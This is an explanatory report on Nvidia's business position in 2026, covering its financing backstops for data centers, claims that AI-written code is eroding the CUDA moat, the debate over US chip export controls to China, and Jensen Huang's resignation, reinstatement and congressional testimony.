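In 2023 Thompson had been reassured that large, profitable cloud companies were buying most of the chips. *Nvidia's Risky Business* describes how their finances changed. Oracle, Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised $108 billion of debt in 2025 and another $194 billion by July 7, 2026. Google announced that it would also raise $85 billion by selling shares. Among the hyperscalers, only Microsoft still had substantial cash left after its investments.

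Nvidia responded by helping its customers find money. It announced partnerships with six financial firms, including BlackRock and Goldman Sachs, to raise over $500 billion from outside investors for data centers. It also offered a backstop of up to 25%, based on the equipment's residual value (what it will still be worth later).

Thompson called the guarantee a price cut "in a certain sense". If it lowers the interest rate on a $10 billion loan by one percentage point, the borrower saves $100 million a year without any change in Nvidia's prices or profit margin. Nvidia could face a cost later if the equipment loses value faster than the lenders expected. Huang argued that AI data centers hold their value because other customers can use them and CUDA keeps improving them. *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) cites an analysis in which the value of a GPU's computing falls by 70% to 80% in two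 years. If that is right, the equipment will be worth much less by the time anyone needs the guarantee.

Thompson compared the plan to the career of Jay Cooke, a banker who sold railroad bonds to ordinary Americans in the 1870s after institutions declined to buy them. Cooke's bank failed in 1873 and set off a financial panic, though the railroad was eventually built. Thompson feared that losses on data centers could reach pension funds and insurers, whose money is supposed to be safe. He acknowledged that Nvidia might lose nothing if AI revenue grew quickly enough. A week after the essay, he reported that Nvidia was backing a data center for OpenAI.

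The need for such deals also weakens the argument based on limited power. A buyer short of money may prefer the chip with the lower purchase price, even if it produces fewer tokens per megawatt. Thompson thought this could favor TPUs and Trainium, although he considered Nvidia's chips likely to be better.

After the midterms, Thompson concluded that politics had become the tightest limit. In Wisconsin, where he lives, both parties ran ads attacking data centers. Texas, which had more than a quarter of the US capacity planned for 2030, elected a governor who had promised to halt their construction, and her defeated opponent had already stopped issuing new permits. Nearly every local ballot measure against data centers had passed or was ahead.

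*AI on the Ballot* treats this as mixed news for Nvidia. Fewer data centers mean fewer chip sales. The damage is worst among neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, because they need new sites, use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively, and in many cases have Nvidia's financial backing. Hyperscalers already have more sites and can invest in their own chips. But a company that can't build a new data center can still replace the chips in an old one, and then tokens per megawatt become very valuable again. The 133-megawatt option in the table above is no longer available. Thompson warned that elections tend to produce opinions that people later regret, and he did not claim that the opposition would be permanent.

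### What "Obituaries" says about CUDA

Thompson published *Obituaries* on November 16, 2026, four days after Huang resigned. In its entry for Nvidia's two years as the world's most valuable company, Thompson argues that the durability of Nvidia's margins was already in doubt before Huang left. CUDA had been a nearly impenetrable moat while customers wrote their own GPU software, and GPT's developers had used it for that reason. The success of language models then undermined that moat.

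Most developers now build on a finished model and never touch CUDA, as Thompson had already observed in 2024. Anthropic's experience is newer evidence of CUDA's weakening. Thompson writes that learning to use TPUs and Trainium was difficult, but that as a result the leading language model does not depend on Nvidia. Anthropic still uses Nvidia's chips because it has learned to run on anything. In August Thompson had written that OpenAI was moving the same way, at least for inference. He thought this explained why Huang's first post on X defended open models, which other companies can run without going through Anthropic or OpenAI.

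The reason Thompson calls "the most devastating" is that language models now write software so well that any moat made of software will eventually disappear. He states this in one sentence, without measurements. His other essays from that autumn offer some support. He had used AI to convert a notes app from Intel's chips to Apple's, and he described gamers doing the same with one game after another.

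Unlike a notes app, however, code for an AI chip has to be fast as well as correct. Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $25,000 and a rival's costs $20,000. If moving a company's software costs $10 million in engineering, the company saves money only if it buys more than 2,000 chips. If AI cuts that cost to $1 million, the threshold falls to 200 chips, and many smaller customers can afford to leave Nvidia. But if the converted code runs at only 80% of the speed, a company needs 250 of the rival's chips to replace 200 of Nvidia's. Either set costs $5 million, so the company never recovers the cost of moving. Thompson's prediction therefore depends more on how fast the AI-written code runs than on how cheaply AI can write it.

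The speed should improve, because an agent can run its code, time it and try again. Thompson pointed out to Huang in March that agents can correct code without human help because it is clear whether a program works. All of Nvidia's software engineers were using coding agents by then, so the same tools are also improving Nvidia's libraries.

Huang had explained in May 2025 why he considered the installed base the real asset: more chips in use attract more developers, who improve the applications, which sells more chips. AI that converts code cheaply would weaken this loop, because applications written for Nvidia's chips could also run on other companies' chips. The installed base would still keep some of its value because, as Huang argued for the financing plan, a lender can more easily find a new user for chips that many companies already run.

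Nvidia's gross margin was 74.9% in the quarter that ended on April 26, 2026, according to The Primer Desk, which cites the company's accounts. But we can't yet tell from Nvidia's prices who is right, because customers who can't get enough chips from anyone will pay high prices whether or not they could switch.

Thompson considered Nvidia's networking and complete systems a more durable moat than CUDA, though Google in particular was challenging it. He expected businesses, governments and neoclouds to keep choosing Nvidia's systems as the easy way to own their hardware. That May, Nvidia had started to report its sales to hyperscalers separately from its other sales. Stratechery describes Nvidia as fighting to keep its chips from becoming a commodity among hyperscalers, while still supplying everything to its other customers.

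## Huang's case for selling to China, and his resignation and return

Since 2022 the US government has limited which chips Nvidia can sell to China. Thompson and Huang discussed these limits in three of their five interviews, and by 2025 they agreed that restricting chips was a mistake. But when Huang resigned in November 2026, Thompson attributed the resignation to how Huang had dealt with the limits.

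### The first controls and the A800

The first controls took effect immediately, in the middle of a financial quarter, shortly before the September 2022 Stratechery interview. Thompson said Nvidia would lose some sales, but his main concern was that the rules might leave a whole market "heavily incentivized to get away from CUDA".

Huang did not address that point. He said the limits left Nvidia plenty of room because they applied to a combination of computing speed and connection speed between chips. Most Chinese customers could switch to other Nvidia products, many of which fit the same sockets, and the rest could apply for a license. As he understood it, the government wanted to monitor one particular use of the chips and was not trying to keep Nvidia out of China.

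Nvidia soon released the A800 for Chinese customers. In *Obituaries*, Thompson describes it as an A100 with a third of its interconnects disabled. The A100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip before the H100. The A800 could calculate as fast as the A100, so the slower connections mattered mainly to customers who trained models on thousands of chips. The H800 that DeepSeek used was a similarly limited version of the H100.

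In October 2023 the US extended its controls to cover both chips. Nvidia then designed the much slower H20 to fit the new limits, and in April 2025 the Trump administration blocked it too.

### Huang's argument in May 2025

Huang met Thompson in Taipei a month after the H20 ban. The administration had just dropped the "diffusion rule", a Biden-era plan to cap the number of AI chips many countries could buy, and Nvidia had announced large projects in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Thompson suggested US policy was now halfway to what Huang wanted. Huang replied that China was 90% of the issue.

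His argument in the Stratechery interview runs roughly as follows:

1. A computing platform succeeds by attracting developers, whose applications attract more customers.
2. Half of the world's AI developers are in China.
3. Export controls will not stop them, because Chinese researchers and companies such as Huawei are among the world's best, and restrictions only make them try harder.
4. If they can't buy American chips, they will build a platform on Chinese ones, and it will spread to other countries.

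He concluded that the US should let Nvidia compete in China if it wants the world's AI to run on American technology.

The second premise is weaker than it sounds. Huang used 50% both for the share of researchers who are Chinese and for the share of developers who are in the Chinese market. He also pointed out that many Chinese researchers work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where a ban on sales to China doesn't affect them. The share of developers Nvidia could lose is therefore probably below half.

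The fourth premise assumes that developers stay on the platform where they start. If Thompson is right that AI will wear away software moats, Chinese developers can later switch from Huawei's chips to Nvidia's or the other way around. Getting them used to CUDA would then bring the US much less influence than Huang expected.

Huang also said the H20 ban had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion of inventory and give up $15 billion of sales, on which he thought the US would have collected about $3 billion in tax. He put the whole Chinese market at $50 billion a year, about as much as Boeing's entire business. These figures don't measure whether the controls work.

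Thompson asked whether chipmaking equipment companies had fared better under US policy because they had lobbied in Washington for years. Huang said Nvidia had only a handful of people there, while most companies its size had hundreds.

### Permission from Washington and resistance from Beijing

By the March 2026 interview, Huang had largely won over the Trump administration. In January it had approved exports of the H200, a powerful chip but not Nvidia's most advanced, on conditions that included adequate supply for American buyers, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). But the Chinese government was holding up sales. Huang told Thompson he was not surprised, since China naturally wanted to develop its own technology. He said that while Nvidia was absent from the Chinese market, Huawei had had a record year and five or six Chinese AI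 chip companies had gone public.

Huang's new reason for wanting American chips in China was that Chinese companies release many of the best open models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen. If their developers work on American hardware, he argued, the models will run well on it when they reach Southeast Asia, Europe and American industry. He called this probably the most important strategic issue for the American technology industry, and told Stratechery he had been "very consistent about that since the very beginning". But in September 2022, when Nvidia could still sell most of its products in China, it was Thompson who brought up the danger to CUDA, and Huang told him Nvidia could work with the restrictions.

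China's resistance complicates Huang's argument. He had warned that a ban would push China to build its own platform, but China was building one even when it was allowed to buy American chips. Huang could reply that the bans gave Huawei its chance and that Nvidia might have kept the market if it had never left, though nobody can now test that. Because of China's resistance, the US cannot restore Nvidia's old position in China just by lifting its restrictions.

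Asked what he had learned about Washington, Huang said he was surprised by "how deep the doomers were integrated" there, referring to people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. He feared they would scare the US into adopting AI too slowly, as Europe had done with the technologies of the last industrial revolution, and he was troubled by polls showing that AI was becoming less popular. He accepted that some people were sincerely worried, but suggested that scaring policymakers also helped some companies raise money and get rules that suited them. Thompson agreed that the public hears only fear when experts try to express a nuanced concern.

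### What Thompson would restrict

In Taipei, Thompson told Huang, "For the record, I agree with you." But he did not want free trade in everything. He thought it was "precisely backwards" to limit chip sales while letting China buy chipmaking equipment, and added that chips are much harder to track than the machines.

Thompson had described the larger risk in *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, a Stratechery article from February 2025. TSMC makes the best American AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory and could attack. Cutting China off from those chips gives it less to lose if TSMC's factories stop, while American AI companies still depend on them. As AI becomes more powerful, China also has more reason to keep the US from having it. Thompson would rather let Chinese companies buy chips made in Taiwan, so that both countries need the factories, and restrict the chipmaking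 equipment that would let China do without them.

A drawback of this policy is that the chips meant to make China dependent would also train its models. The policy also requires China to accept the dependence, and by March 2026 its government was reluctant to do so.

Thompson's comments on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 help explain why he cared so much about equipment. This supercomputer links 384 Huawei chips, compared with 72 GPUs in Nvidia's comparable rack. In a 2025 Update that he quoted in *AI on the Ballot*, Thompson wrote that the Huawei system was bigger, less reliable and almost certainly far more expensive to make, and that nobody with a choice would buy it. Chinese companies had no choice, but because they had plenty of electricity, Huang's argument about tokens per megawatt mattered less to them than getting as much computing as possible.

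Plentiful electricity can make up for chips that use power inefficiently, but not for a shortage of chips. If Chinese factories made a million AI chips a year, and each did a third of the work of an Nvidia chip, together they would do the work of about 333,000 Nvidia chips, however much power China had. To get more computing capacity, China would have to make more chips or better ones, and it would need chipmaking equipment to do either. Thompson warned that once China can make leading-edge chips, its ability to build power stations may give it an advantage that the US can't overcome.

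### The case for controls

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the strongest arguments for restricting chip exports to China in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from January 2025. He expected AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and to take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars to build. If China could get that many chips, he argued, both it and the US would have such systems, and China might pull ahead militarily by devoting more of its resources to military uses. If it couldn't, the US and its allies would lead for at least a while, and might then extend their lead because AI can help build better AI.

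Amodei did not think DeepSeek's success proved that export controls had failed. DeepSeek's chips appeared to be a mix of some the US had not yet banned, some bought before a ban, and some that were probably smuggled. Smugglers might move tens of thousands of chips, but he thought they would struggle to hide millions. In his view, the controls only have to keep China from reaching the largest scale. In December 2026, he still opposed selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

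Most of this argument concerns military power, so Huang does not answer it by complaining about "doomers." Both men also have money at stake, since Huang wants to sell in China and Amodei's company competes with Chinese models.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attacked Huang's premises more directly in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He argued that it matters little whose chip runs a model, and that Nvidia would not face real competition for a long time, because everyone is short of computing power and China can make only a limited number of much worse chips. The shortage is a serious problem for Huang's case, because when Nvidia can sell everything it makes, every chip sold to China is one another customer can't have, and refusing the sale may cost Nvidia little.

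Several of these disagreements are about facts. Huang and Mowshowitz differ on how many useful AI chips China can make. Huawei's record year doesn't settle this, because the answer depends on the number of chips and their performance, and Huawei sells many other things. They also differ on whether American sales would slow China's own chipmaking, and the Chinese government's behavior since the H200 approval counts against Huang's view. The scale of smuggling is also disputed, and it matters because Amodei's argument holds if tens of thousands of chips are smuggled but not if millions are.

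Thompson and Amodei both want to restrict equipment, as does Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who told senators in June 2026 that such controls were crucial. But Amodei thinks a temporary American lead is very valuable, while Thompson fears what China might do to Taiwan to end it, and better data would not resolve that disagreement.

### The rules in December 2026

China still can't buy Nvidia's most advanced chips. The US permits sales of the H200 under the January conditions, but Nvidia announced in November that it was "no longer shipping" the H200 and some other chips to China.

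Chinese companies could also legally rent Nvidia's best chips in data centers outside China. A company in Shanghai can train a model on chips in Singapore almost as easily as on chips next door. Supporters of controls called this a loophole, though the owner of a rented chip can cut off the customer, which a seller can't do after a sale. *No Leather Jacket Required* (Patience, 2026) reports that Washington issued a rule restricting the rental of American chips to Chinese companies on November 16, the day *Obituaries* appeared.

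### Resignation

Huang resigned on November 12, 2026, after reports of an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia. CBS News' *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing* (2026) describes her as a suspected Chinese spy. Huang denies giving her confidential information. Nobody has proved publicly that she was a spy or that Nvidia broke the export rules. Tsai (2026), in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang*, wrote that he had seen conflicting information on both points.

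Thompson thought the scandal was only the nominal cause. In his view, people in power had come to regard Nvidia as a defense contractor, which has to care about what the government is trying to achieve, and Huang never adjusted. Huang disagreed strongly with the controls, and according to Thompson, Nvidia did "the bare minimum to abide by the letter of the law, never the spirit", starting with the A800.

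Thompson thought Nvidia had probably overseen its customers in Singapore the same way. Megaspeed officially rented out chips, which was legal, but it allegedly helped move them to China. Thompson mentioned claims that the Chinese military was one of Megaspeed's customers, but stressed that these were "whispers".

Thompson's judgment of Nvidia's conduct had become harsher. In May 2025 he had sympathized with Huang over the H20, which he said Nvidia had "basically designed to the previous administration's specs" before a new administration banned it. A company facing an exact numerical limit has reason to design right up to it, and a government that wants something else can change the number, as the US did in 2023. Thompson's criticism is more convincing on Megaspeed, because a seller can always ask more questions about where its chips are going. His two views are also compatible, since a company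 may be right that a policy is foolish and still be unwise to work around it.

Andrew Sharp's essay *Jensen Huang Was Always Going to Lose* makes a harsher charge than minimal compliance. According to the summary in Thompson and Sharp's weekly newsletter, Huang had spent four years "substituting his own judgment for that of the U.S. government" and his downfall was inevitable. On November 18, Thompson wrote in *Nvidia Earnings; Office Convergence; OS Wars, AI Edition* (2026) that Nvidia's latest earnings showed why Huang "probably isn't coming back", according to the article's summary.

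### Return

Huang returned five days later. On the evening of November 22, President Trump said he hoped the board would rehire Huang, then called the board, which unanimously reinstated him the next morning. The directors said they were satisfied with Huang's candor and, after hearing from senior government officials, were confident his return posed no risk to national security. Their investigation continues, and they have set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export controls. Nvidia's shares rose 31% on the day he was reinstated, after falling 14% the previous Friday.

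Trump's intervention complicates Thompson's thesis, because even if others in the government had turned against Huang over his attitude to the controls, Trump had not. The hostility came from parts of Congress and from officials who favor a harder line on China, and they could not prevent his return. But Nvidia stopped shipping even legal H200s while he was away, which suggests that its determination to sell to China owed a lot to him.

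Mowshowitz (2026), in *Jensen Huang Reinstated As Nvidia CEO at Behest of President Trump*, called Huang's return "a clear and present danger to national security". He expected Nvidia to go back to selling as many chips as possible to China and to people who would smuggle them there. He also objected to how the return happened, because he thought Huang had made himself impossible to fire by ensuring that Nvidia would collapse without him. Mowshowitz admitted he had been wrong to predict that Huang would not return, and conceded that losing Huang might be the greater danger.

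Huang then had to defend his China policy to Congress. He had previously been certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China, but in nearly 12 hours of closed-door questioning on December 1, he mostly answered that he did not know or could not recall, according to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026). Curi (2026) reported in *Willful blindness* that a Republican chair said Huang had "recanted". Two days later, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He still maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

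Huang still argued for selling to China. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he repeated that the world's AI should run on American technology. He also accepted that Americans should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, and promised that Nvidia would comply fully with whatever policy the government chose. He described new tracking technology and compliance jobs, but said no company could stop smuggling alone.

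He made a narrower denial in the same statement, writing that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it suspected of passing them on to China. That could be true even if many chips reached China, provided Nvidia did not suspect the buyers. Congress and the board are still investigating whether Nvidia should have suspected Megaspeed.

Senator Elizabeth Warren asked at a Senate Banking Committee hearing why the government had let Huang put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department enforces the export controls, to be used if he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.
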